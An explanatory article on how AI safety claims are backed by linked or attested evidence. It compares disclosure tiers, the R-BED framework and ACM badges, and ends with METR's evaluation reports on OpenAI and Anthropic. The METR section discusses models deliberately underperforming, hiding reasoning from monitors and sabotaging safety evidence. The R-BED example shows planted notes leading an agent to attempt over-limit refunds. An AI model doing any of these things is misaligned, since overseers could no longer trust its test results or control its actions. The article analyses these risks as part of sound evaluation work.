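# Evidence-linked and attested claims about AI safety

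## What do "evidence-linked" and "attested" mean for an AI safety claim?

Companies that develop large AI models publish statements about how safe those models are, often in a system card, the document a developer releases with a model to report its tests, safeguards and remaining risks. These statements are assurance claims, which attribute a safety or security property to an AI system or its developer in order to justify reliance. An evidence-linked claim is published with a pointer to specific evidence that any reader can open and compare with the claim. An attested claim is one that a named party vouches for but whose evidence the reader cannot inspect. Neither term is official. Auditors, safety engineers and philosophers have all worked on parts of the distinction, but they use conflicting terms.

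Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of a chatbot and publishes the claim "The filter blocks 97 percent of requests for help in writing malware." In one version, the claim links to 2,000 test requests, the chatbot's reply to each, the rules graders used to decide whether a reply counted as blocked, and the filter's version number. In the other version, the next sentence is "Our safety team confirmed this in internal testing."

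A reader of the linked version can check the arithmetic by confirming that 1,940 of the 2,000 replies are marked "blocked". They can read the other sixty to see whether they contain textbook exercises or working ransomware. They may also find that every request is in English, or that the graders scored half an answer as a block. With access to the chatbot, they can send the same requests again.

A reader can do much less to check the other version. They can consider how often the company has been right before and what it would lose by being wrong. They can also attack the filter themselves, but that produces new evidence without examining the company's own. The number may still be correct, and may even rest on a larger and harder test than the public one, but the reader can't tell.

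### Claim, argument and evidence

The linked transcripts show what happened to 2,000 requests, but they don't show that the chatbot is safe to release. Deciding that also takes an argument, and safety engineers call the argument and its evidence a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given setting. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) The method is much older than its use in AI, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) counts six decades of it, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors. In several industries it replaced design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics had objected that a company could follow every rule without ever assessing the safety of its whole system.

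Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objective is what the developer must show, for example that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence includes test reports and expert consultations. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence establishes the objective. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. A safety case must also be about an outcome. The statement "We tested the filter with state-of-the-art methods" doesn't qualify, because it describes a process without establishing whether the filter works.

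The invented filter's 3 percent figure could be correct and publicly documented and still support a poor conclusion. The argument would need at least three steps that the transcripts don't contain: that the test requests resemble what real attackers send, that the filter in the test is the filter in the product, and that letting 3 percent through is tolerable. The last step is weaker than it looks because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 percent.

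The wording of a claim also determines which evidence is relevant. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between absolute claims that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose and marginal claims that it is at least as safe as some comparator. "This filter is no worse than last year's" is a marginal claim, so it needs links to results for both filters.

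A safety claim involves three parties. The developer writes the claim and usually owns the evidence. An outside evaluator, meaning an organisation separate from the developer, tests the model or reviews the developer's reasoning. A decision-maker then acts on the claim, such as a board deciding whether to release the model, a regulator deciding whether to license it, or a customer deciding whether to buy it. Buhl and colleagues describe the same sequence of production, review and decision, but they allow the reviewer to sit inside the company and note that a regulator sometimes both reviews and decides. A member of the public who reads a system card is in a weaker position because they have only the published text and whatever it links to.

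Critics object that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe that they do. The difficulty is more basic for AI. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to make a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, so full and correct safety cases are out of reach for now. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan still called the debate over such cases "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Developers today therefore publish mostly parts of a safety case, such as a claim or a test result, and the reader often has to reconstruct the argument.

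### "Verifiable claims" in 2020

The AI field's version of the idea goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI. It started from the complaint that companies had adopted many nonbinding ethics principles, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own. The report points out that air passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions around an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety.

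The remedy was to make claims that others could test. Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof. Evidence can only make most claims about AI development more or less probable. The researchers' examples of developers' statements range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a general promise to act in line with society's interests. It is hard to see what would falsify the general promise, and they call vagueness perhaps the most critical obstacle to checking claims.

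Brundage and colleagues adopted Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a scheme that aviation, nuclear and defence engineers already used. A claim is an assertion put forward for general acceptance, typically about a property of a system. An argument links evidence to the claim, and it can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. Evidence can come from the design, the development process, past experience, testing or formal analysis. A claim asserted as true without justification is called an assumption. By these definitions, "our safety team confirmed this" gives the public little more than an assumption. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) traces the 2020 report to a second source, financial audit, where independent checking of evidence has long been routine.

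Brundage and colleagues wanted confidence in a claim to be proportional to the available evidence. They feared that without checkable claims, people would swing between blind trust and blind rejection, and developers would cut corners to keep up with competitors. So they proposed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, including third-party audits, audit trails and secure chips. They also acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified at all.

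A claim can be "verifiable" in this sense without being "evidence-linked". The filter sentence is verifiable in both versions because it is falsifiable and transcripts could bear on it, but only one version comes with the transcripts. The 2020 definition concerns whether evidence could bear on a claim, so a company can satisfy it without publishing any evidence.

### Four meanings of "attestation"

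"Attested" needs more care, because the word has at least four established uses and they disagree about whether anyone has checked anything.

In ordinary speech, to attest is to bear witness. Philosophers call this testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out their main dispute about it. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt. Neither view treats a speaker's word alone as a check on the claim. A traveller seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel, which favours the non-reductionists, but a reader seems less entitled to believe an anonymous blog, which favours the reductionists. The two sides arguably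 come close to agreeing about a company that vouches for its own filter, because the company profits if people believe it, and even a non-reductionist could count that as a reason for doubt.

Standards bodies use the term more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines attestation as issuing a statement that specified requirements have been shown to be met. The statement follows testing or inspection, a review of the results, and a decision, in that order. It is called a declaration if the supplier issues it, and a certification if the issuer is an independent body with no interest in using the product.

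US government software purchasing provides an example of attestation by a supplier. The *Self Attestation Common Form* (2024), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, listed minimum practices for secure software development. Federal agencies could use covered software only if its producer had first attested to following these practices. The White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement on January 23, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Agencies may still choose to use the form.

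Accountants use "attest" to mean nearly the opposite of self-attestation. In PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard of the US board that oversees auditors, an attest engagement is one in which an accountant reports on subject matter, or on an assertion, for which another party is responsible. The accountant must gather evidence and stay independent in attitude, and should decline the job if the criteria are so vague that competent people could not ordinarily reach similar measurements. A claim like "the filter is strong" would probably be too vague. In an examination the accountant aims to give an opinion, while in a review, which is much smaller in scope, they conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. A footnote in the standard warns that state laws use "attest" in other senses.

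In computer security, attestation is a procedure between machines. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes three roles. An Attester, typically a device, produces signed evidence about its own state. A Verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy. A Relying Party uses the Verifier's result to decide, for instance, whether to let the device onto a network. The evidence can build up in layers as the device starts: code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before launching it. The result can show which software a device runs. Whether that software is any good is a separate question, and the paper refers to devices in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

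In accounting, the attester does the checking, but in remote attestation, the attester is the device that another party checks.

From here on, "attested" means that a named party vouches for a claim and the reader cannot see the evidence. An attested claim is also privately verified if an independent party has checked it against evidence that the public cannot see, and unverified if no independent party has checked it against evidence. A supplier's declaration with closed files is attested, and it is unverified unless someone independent has examined the files. An accountant's favourable report on private ledgers is attested and privately verified. A device's signed measurement would be evidence-linked if its owner published it with everything needed to check the signature, although engineers call this "attestation".

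### Who vouches, who has seen the evidence, and whether it is enough

Much of the confusion comes from using one label for three questions: who vouches for a claim, who has seen the evidence, and whether the evidence supports the claim. Researchers have proposed finer labelling schemes, but even without them, variants of the filter example show that answering one question doesn't answer the others.

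| What happens | Who vouches | Who can see the evidence | Does the evidence support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company links the 2,000 transcripts | The company | Anyone | Any reader can judge |
| The company cites internal tests | The company | Company staff | The public cannot judge |
| An evaluator reads the transcripts under confidentiality and confirms the count | The company and the evaluator | Company staff and the evaluator | The evaluator can judge; the public relies on the evaluator |
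| The company links transcripts for an older filter | The company | Anyone | Not without a reason to think the two filters behave alike |

An outside name on a report is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The ISO/IEC vocabulary counts an external consultant's work as the supplier's own if the consultant acts for the supplier and under its control. Readers therefore need to know who controlled the evaluator's work as well as who signed the report.

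A claim can be evidence-linked but still unverified, for example when a company links 2,000 transcripts that nobody outside the company ever opens. After a confidential review, as in the third row of the table, someone independent has checked the claim, but readers still have to take it on trust.

Calling a claim "evidence-linked" or "attested" does not establish its validity, the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives the example of a recorded human approval. A cryptographic fingerprint of the record, lodged with an outside service, can show that nobody has altered the record since a certain time, but not that the person who approved had read what they were approving. The paper therefore describes an evidence claim by its assumptions and limitations as well as by the event and the property at issue.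 *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with data protection, similarly argues that an item of evidence has meaning only relative to a specified claim, and that even with a formal proof about a protocol, someone must still show that the running software matches the proof's assumptions.

ISO/IEC's vocabulary also distinguishes verification from validation, which fits safety claims well. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. A patient reader could verify the 97 percent figure from the transcripts in an afternoon. The claim that the filter will hold against next month's attackers is about future use, so the same transcripts can at most make it plausible.

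## How do researchers label the support behind a claim?

Researchers have designed several schemes for labeling the support behind a claim. Some are based on who can see the evidence, and others on who produced it or whether it supports the claim. So a hypothetical claim that a filter blocks 97 percent of malware requests could earn a good label under one scheme and no label under another.

### Three disclosure tiers

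The simplest approach sorts claims by access. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for claims in papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The rules would apply only when a paper uses its results to argue that a frontier model is safe enough. "The filter blocked 1,940 of 2,000 requests" is a description, so the rules would not cover it. They would apply if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion went on to say that the model is therefore fit for release. Researchers would then declare a tier for each such claim in an inventory.

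- **Public** is the default tier, for evidence whose release would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks. The writers must publish the test prompts, code, scoring rules, data (or a stand-in for it), exact model version and enough instructions to rerun the test. The claim then has full ordinary empirical support.
- **Controlled** is for evidence that is too risky to publish but that outsiders can review in confidence. A conference panel or approved independent auditors get private access. The public gets a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered. The claim has strong but qualified support.
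- **Restricted** is for evidence that even confidential reviewers cannot see, such as a live test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. The writers must publish the claim and explain why neither of the other tiers is possible. The claim may serve only as context or description.

Vishwarupe and colleagues apply a rule they call "right-scaling" to the restricted tier. A claim whose evidence no outsider can review may stay in the paper, but it may not support the conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that its release is justified. If a paper's main empirical contribution depends on such a claim, NeurIPS should not accept the paper as an empirical safety paper. The rule keeps unreviewed evidence from gaining authority through peer review, without presuming that the claim is false.

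Their worked example is an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. A claim about its refusal rate on a public test set goes in the public tier. The claim that the model stays below a danger threshold for weapons assistance rests on 2,400 secret prompts, so it goes in the controlled tier. A remark that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation of incidents goes in the restricted tier.

The imaginary panel finds the threshold claim "adequately supported" within its stated scope, with substantial caveats. The automated judge disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8 percent of a 200-prompt sample, and the paper's threshold calculation did not account for that error. Nobody tested the model with agent tools or checked whether it behaved differently when it recognised a test. A "controlled" label therefore means that qualified outsiders examined the claim, but readers still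 need to read what those outsiders found.

One objection is that the rule could sideline true and important findings, because the most important safety tests are often the most secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that an inability to share evidence even with a confidential panel "is information about the claim, not a reason to exempt it". This seems right for a scientific paper, but the rule does less to constrain a company, which can release its model anyway and give its reasons in a system card.

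The scheme is still a proposal. For 2026, the conference has instead created an official track for studies that retest published results, as described in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*.

### Statuses and independence levels

Knowing who may see the evidence doesn't settle whether it is any good. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, grades that directly. The name stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, a framework for deciding whether to deploy a "configured system", meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and setting. Each material claim about the system gets exactly one of four statuses:

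- **Supported (bounded)**: adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the stated population, versions, time window and conditions.
- **Refuted**: admissible evidence shows that the system violated a required condition or control.
- **Unresolved**: crucial evidence is missing or inadequate, for instance because the tests covered too little or the testers were not independent enough.
- **Not applicable**: a written justification, open to review, explains why the claim doesn't apply.

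For a claim about a rate, the evaluator must set the highest tolerable rate before testing. The claim counts as Supported only if the upper end of the result's confidence interval is at or below that threshold. Sixty of the 2,000 malware requests (3 percent) got past the filter, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 3.8 percent. The claim would be Supported if the company had set its tolerance at 4 percent, but Unresolved at 3 percent, even though the observed rate equals that tolerance.

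Srivastava gives the invented example of a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. Planted notes led it to attempt an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 trials, which refuted the claim that such notes could never override policy. A second claim, that a check on the server would stop over-limit refunds, stayed Unresolved. None got through in 25 forced attempts, but that was too few to rule out a failure rate above the 10 percent limit. The claim became Supported after an independent reviewer reran the test on a new control and found no failures in 60 attempts.

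Even then, the rules allowed the agent to run only in a limited pilot. A third claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, was still Unresolved because nobody had evidence from realistic use. Srivastava treats that claim as an absolute prohibition, and the rules forbid full deployment while such a claim is Unresolved.

R-BED also records how far the people who produced the evidence are from the people who build or operate the system:

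- **I0**: the building or operating team assessed itself.
- **I1**: a separate team did the work, but in the same reporting line.
- **I2**: an independent function inside the organisation did it, with its own reporting line.
- **I3**: an external party did it, with no commercial dependence on the outcome.

If a claim concerns severe or irreversible harm, I0 evidence alone is not enough to authorise deployment. Srivastava warns that independence "does not make it correct", so the framework keeps the independence level separate from the claim's status. For example, an I3 evaluator can run a poor test and leave a claim Unresolved.

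Safeguards have their own scale. A safeguard is at L0 when it merely exists. It reaches L1 after a design review, L2 when measurements meet thresholds set in advance, and L3 when an independent party has verified those measurements.

R-BED is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who says nobody has validated it. He hypothesizes that trained reviewers would agree on a claim's status more often than chance. Until someone tests this, a "Supported" label might depend a good deal on who assigns it.

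### Badges for research artefacts

Badges for computing research are older and already in use. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, awards them for artefacts (digital objects such as software, input data and raw results). ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) sets out three kinds of badge.

**Artifacts Available** means the authors have put relevant artefacts in a permanent public archive. The artefacts need not be complete or have been evaluated, but they must "add value beyond the text in the article".

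**Artifacts Evaluated** means the artefacts passed an independent audit. They can stay private as long as the reviewers can see them. The lower level, Functional, requires artefacts to be documented, relevant to the paper, as complete as possible and able to run. The higher level, Reusable, requires them to be careful and structured enough for other researchers to build on.

**Results Validated** means that someone other than the authors obtained the paper's main results, within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment. This badge also has two levels. Under the current definitions in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "Reproduced" means that another team got the result using the authors' artefacts, while "Replicated" means that the team used artefacts it developed independently, which is stronger evidence. ACM swapped the two names in 2020, so they have the opposite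 meanings on badges issued up to May 14 of that year.

A paper can hold any combination of the three badges. EAPLS (2021), a European association for programming-language research, has adopted nearly the same definitions, and SPLASH is offering the badges at its 2026 conference, according to its *Call for Artifacts*. Vishwarupe and colleagues modeled their own labels on the badges.

ACM's badges separate access from review, which would be useful for AI safety claims, but each badge applies to a whole paper. A system card contains many claims with very different support, so each claim would need its own badges.

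### One claim under all three schemes

Suppose a company decides in advance to tolerate a 4 percent failure rate for its malware filter. It then finds that 60 of 2,000 malware requests (3 percent) get past the filter, and argues in a paper that its frontier model is therefore safe enough to release. How researchers label the support for that claim depends on what happens to the evidence.

| What happens to the evidence | Disclosure tier | R-BED status and independence | ACM badges |
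|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes everything needed to rerun the test, and no outsider examines it | Public: full support | Supported (bounded), I0 | Available |
| An outside team with no commercial stake reruns the test using confidential files | Controlled: strong but qualified support | Supported (bounded), I3 | Evaluated and Reproduced are possible; Available is not |
| An internal audit department with its own reporting line reruns the test, and no outsider may see the files | Restricted: context only | Supported (bounded), I2 | None |
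| An outside team writes its own 2,000 requests, finds a similar failure rate and publishes everything | Public, for the outside team's paper | Supported (bounded), I3 | Replicated |

The two schemes give opposite answers about release in the first and third rows. When the company publishes everything, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let it argue for release, even if nobody has opened the files. If malware counted as a high-consequence harm, R-BED would not allow deployment on that evidence, because it came only from the company's own team. When an internal department does the test in secret, R-BED could allow deployment, but Vishwarupe and colleagues would forbid the paper from using the result to justify deployment.

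This disagreement makes sense because the schemes measure different things. The disclosure tiers measure access and use it to limit what the writers may conclude. R-BED measures the result and the independence of the testers. Neither scale records whether the public can see anything. ACM has separate badges for access, review and independent results, but no rule about what anyone may conclude from them.

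### Four hard cases

If a company linked its 97 percent claim to a document that only repeats the claim, all three schemes would reject the document as support. Vishwarupe and colleagues tell reviewers to treat a claim as unsupported if it comes with neither prompts, scoring rules and a model version nor a reason for withholding them. Under R-BED, the claim would be Unresolved. ACM would refuse the Available badge because the document adds nothing beyond the text.

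The ACM requirement is easy to meet, though, because ACM accepts artefacts as simple as the data behind a figure. A spreadsheet with "blocked" entered 1,940 times might qualify. Readers could use it to check the count but not whether the graders were right.

Withdrawn models are harder. A company can publish every prompt and still leave outsiders with nothing to run them on. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report 22 model retirements at three providers, with a median of about 16 months between release and retirement. (A provider can keep a retired model's files, but outsiders lose the public service.)

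Testing a retired model's replacement is a poor substitute for testing the model itself. Ku and Siddiqui compared one retired model with the replacement its host recommended, on 50 cases where each model had to approve or decline. The usual decision differed in 19 of them (38 percent). They paired existing outputs, and the two models had run with different settings, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of how often replacements differ. It is enough to show that a reader can't assume a replacement behaves like the original.

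The labels used by Vishwarupe and colleagues reflect the evidence at the time of peer review and have no expiry date, so they don't answer this question. R-BED partly does. The claim can stay Supported for the old version until the evidence expires. If a major model change affects evidence that depends critically on the model, that evidence becomes invalid and the claim about the current system goes back to Unresolved. But no R-BED status records whether anyone can still rerun the old test.

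ACM's badges have the same weakness. The archived prompts still count as Available, and a Reproduced badge records that another team once reproduced the results. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, examined 97 artefacts with that badge from two security conferences and could reuse only 43. About 12 percent were impossible to find or lacked key parts. Of the complete ones, 27 percent needed resources that may be hard to obtain and 22 percent did not run within an hour. An hour is a strict limit and the study was small, but these artefacts had already passed the most demanding kind of review.

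The schemes differ more on how to label a claim when an auditor writes, "We examined the company's private files and confirm the 97 percent figure." Vishwarupe and colleagues would put the claim in the controlled tier if the auditor is independent, has the relevant expertise and has an established process for protecting sensitive material. They would also require the public summary, the redaction reasons and the scope statement, so a one-sentence confirmation would not qualify.

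R-BED's independence levels fit this case badly because they describe who produced the evidence. The company's own team ran the tests, so the evidence is still I0 after the auditor reads it. The filter is a safeguard, so the audit could count separately on the safeguard ladder and raise the filter to L3. Srivastava also leaves it unclear whether an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a "commercial dependence on the outcome".

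ACM could award an Evaluated badge if the auditor's work met the conference's review procedures. A Validated badge requires obtaining the result again, so an auditor who only read the files would not qualify for one.

The last case is a claim of absence, such as "We know of no evidence that the filter fails." Vishwarupe and colleagues cover claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but only under a stated evaluation regime, and this sentence doesn't state one. None of their tiers fits it. The restricted tier is for evidence too sensitive to show, and here there may be no evidence.

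R-BED deals with this case best. Srivastava writes that an absence of signals from something nobody monitors is "Unresolved, never evidence of safety". If the company did run tests and found no failures, R-BED can turn the number of clean trials into an upper limit on the failure rate. But read literally, the company's sentence describes what it knows, not the filter, and R-BED has no status for such a claim. ACM has nothing to badge, and a missing badge isn't a bad sign because participation is optional.

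### How people could game the labels

The easiest way to abuse the disclosure tiers would be for a company to call embarrassing transcripts dangerous and ask for the controlled tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that reviewers can challenge the choice of tier, and the confidential panel can rule that the material isn't sensitive enough to withhold. Writers who refuse to change tier would get a "Restricted Claim" label, and those who claimed secrecy in bad faith would have their papers rejected.

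This reply depends on a panel that would not exist in the first year. Until then, ordinary reviewers would check that the declarations are present and coherent, and pass specialised questions to experts. The panel would start as a pilot covering at most five papers per review cycle.

Developers could also avoid the rules, for example by training a small but dangerous model that stays below the computing threshold for a "frontier" model. To prevent this, Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the rules to any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous cyberattack or self-replication, regardless of the model's size or the test's result.

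Friendly reviewers are harder to guard against, because few people are qualified to review and many of them have ties to the labs. Vishwarupe and colleagues would bar panel members who had co-authored work with the submitters in the past five years, and academics who had received funding from a frontier lab in the past two. The conference would choose which institution hosts each review, so that submitters could not pick a lenient one. The funding rule for evaluation organisations still leaves a gap. Their staff may sit on the panel if no single developer provides most of the organisation's money, so staff from an organisation that got 40 percent of its budget from each of two developers would qualify.

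The problem with ACM's badges is loose wording. cTuning (2020), which helps run artefact evaluations, called the criteria for the reusable artefact badge "quite vague". Authors can therefore earn the same badge with less work at a lenient conference.

R-BED fixes the threshold first, which prevents the common trick of choosing a target after seeing the result. But a company could still split a large model change into many small patches. Under R-BED's default rules, a major change can invalidate evidence, while a patch triggers at most a review. Srivastava concedes that the framework doesn't model how patches accumulate, and suggests that organisations set a cumulative limit. He also lists gaming the ratings as an open problem, and warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

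Selective disclosure can distort a summary even when every individual label is correct. Suppose a company makes 20 safety claims and discloses the evidence for 8 of them, and that evidence fully supports 6. The company could advertise that 75 percent of its checkable claims hold up. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) scores claims in the output of AI systems, not claims by their developers, but its formula would prevent this. Its main score divides the number of fully supported claims by the total number under evaluation, including those with missing or inaccessible evidence, so this company would score 6/20, or 30 percent. The 75 percent figure may appear only alongside the share of claims that anyone could assess, here 40 percent. Hiding evidence can't raise the main score, but whoever decides which statements count as claims can still change it.

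## How do outside evaluators report what they have not verified?

Outside evaluators rarely see everything that bears on a claim. A company may let them test a model but only describe how it trained the model. Their reports then mix results they measured with what the company told them, and readers need to know which is which. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, has tried several ways of marking the difference in its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic.

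### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. The report considers two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of humans. METR concluded that neither danger was likely to arise from this model or from OpenAI's models over the following six months, unless progress broke sharply from its trend.

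The main measurement was the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR ran the model on software tasks, most of which human contractors had already completed in timed attempts, and fitted a curve relating success to task length. The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5, the earlier model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

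A modest score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could and the testers had the right tools. OpenAI knew more about both than METR did, so METR sent it a checklist of questions and got answers to the most critical ones five days later. The report has a table pairing five assumptions behind the risk assessment with summaries of OpenAI's assertions. The version below adds METR's own checks.

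| Assumption behind the conclusion | What OpenAI asserted | What the evaluators checked themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or otherwise make the results misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities, and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | They looked at 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance |
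| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than the evaluators would assume | They compared its scores and its reasoning with GPT-5's |
| The results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results, and has shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically | They tried OpenAI's own Codex software for running the model, which seemed to do worse than theirs |
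| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and lets it do security-critical work only with some human oversight | None reported |
| The assumptions behind a 20-hour upper limit on near-future time horizons are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | They projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes from their own data |

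METR writes of OpenAI's attested claims, "We have not independently verified these statements", and adds that it assumes they are true for the purposes of the assessment.

Some of the assertions are also narrower than the assumptions they support. OpenAI denied *direct* training pressure to hide reasoning, but the assumption rules out any training that would encourage hiding. Indirect pressure could have the same effect if, for example, rewarding a model for harmless-looking answers also taught it to write harmless-looking reasoning. The monitoring assurance is about GPT-5, so extending it to the new model requires a further assumption.

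The entry for the 20-hour limit is the least useful to an outsider because METR states only that OpenAI told it something, without making a claim that could turn out to be false. One key input was a 60-day allowance for models that OpenAI might have been using before release. METR does add that it chose this allowance before OpenAI shared anything about it.

### If one of the assertions is false

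If OpenAI had suppressed the model's coding ability, the figure of 2 hours 42 minutes would describe a weakened model, and METR's forecast would start too low. METR made the forecast by estimating how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, applying the 60-day allowance and taking the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections. This gave the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR judged that most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

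A small error would push the estimate past that limit. If the model's true time horizon were one and a half times the measured one, or about four hours, the same calculation at the same growth rate would give just over 20 hours. Four hours is well inside the measurement's confidence interval, so evaluators couldn't detect suppression on that scale from the score alone. METR considers even 20 hours too low for either threat, so passing it wouldn't show that the model was dangerous, but the published argument doesn't cover longer time horizons.

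The evaluators' other checks would help less than they seem to. If a model underperformed on purpose, its reasoning might reveal this, but a model whose developer had trained an ability out of it would try and fail. METR also points to benchmark scores and to the developer's expectations from scaling laws, but the expectations and at least some of the scores came from OpenAI, so they would be suspect too if OpenAI had misled METR about suppression. The best independent evidence is probably two long programming tasks that METR scored by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, but those attempts also used the versions of the model that OpenAI supplied.

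One of METR's measurements depends partly on OpenAI's assurance about training pressure. METR used an automated monitor to search some of the transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. The monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples. These results would count for much less if the assurance were false and training had taught the model to keep thoughts of underperforming out of its visible reasoning.

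The assurance about sabotage matters less to the time-horizon estimate, because METR ran the time-horizon tests itself. If the assurance were false, any evidence OpenAI gathered with the model's help could be unreliable. METR calls its own evidence against deliberate underperformance "weak" and says it is less confident than it would like to be. It does not say how much the conclusion would change if any one assertion were false.

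### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

The report on OpenAI's model took the company's assertions as premises. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) instead assessed Anthropic's own argument, accepting its conclusion but rejecting the case for it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research and development as "very low". It argues that Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Several tests that might have shown this were no longer informative. The model scored near the maximum on one internal set of research tasks. On another, Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the model had scored below 0.6, but it scored 0.613.

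That left a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a better than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to the software around it. The published result was that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR thought the staff's answers gave little evidence about whether the risk was very low, because the most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1 percent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

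The wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a stricter safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these problems and the small sample minor. It was more worried that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, which it had found in its randomised trials with software developers.

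Five of the 16 employees had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic's staff followed up only with those five, which could only make the overall result more reassuring. The staff reported that the five had been forecasting a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but noted that it had received only summaries of these conversations.

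One of the five never directly answered the question. According to the summary of METR's original review, Anthropic had miscounted this missing response as a negative one. The accurate count was fifteen people who put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one who gave no direct answer. Anthropic told METR about this in private correspondence, so a member of the public with only the Risk Report could not have caught the error.

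METR also criticised the reasoning that connects the survey to the conclusion. It argued that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction. It also objected that Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for every other field without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

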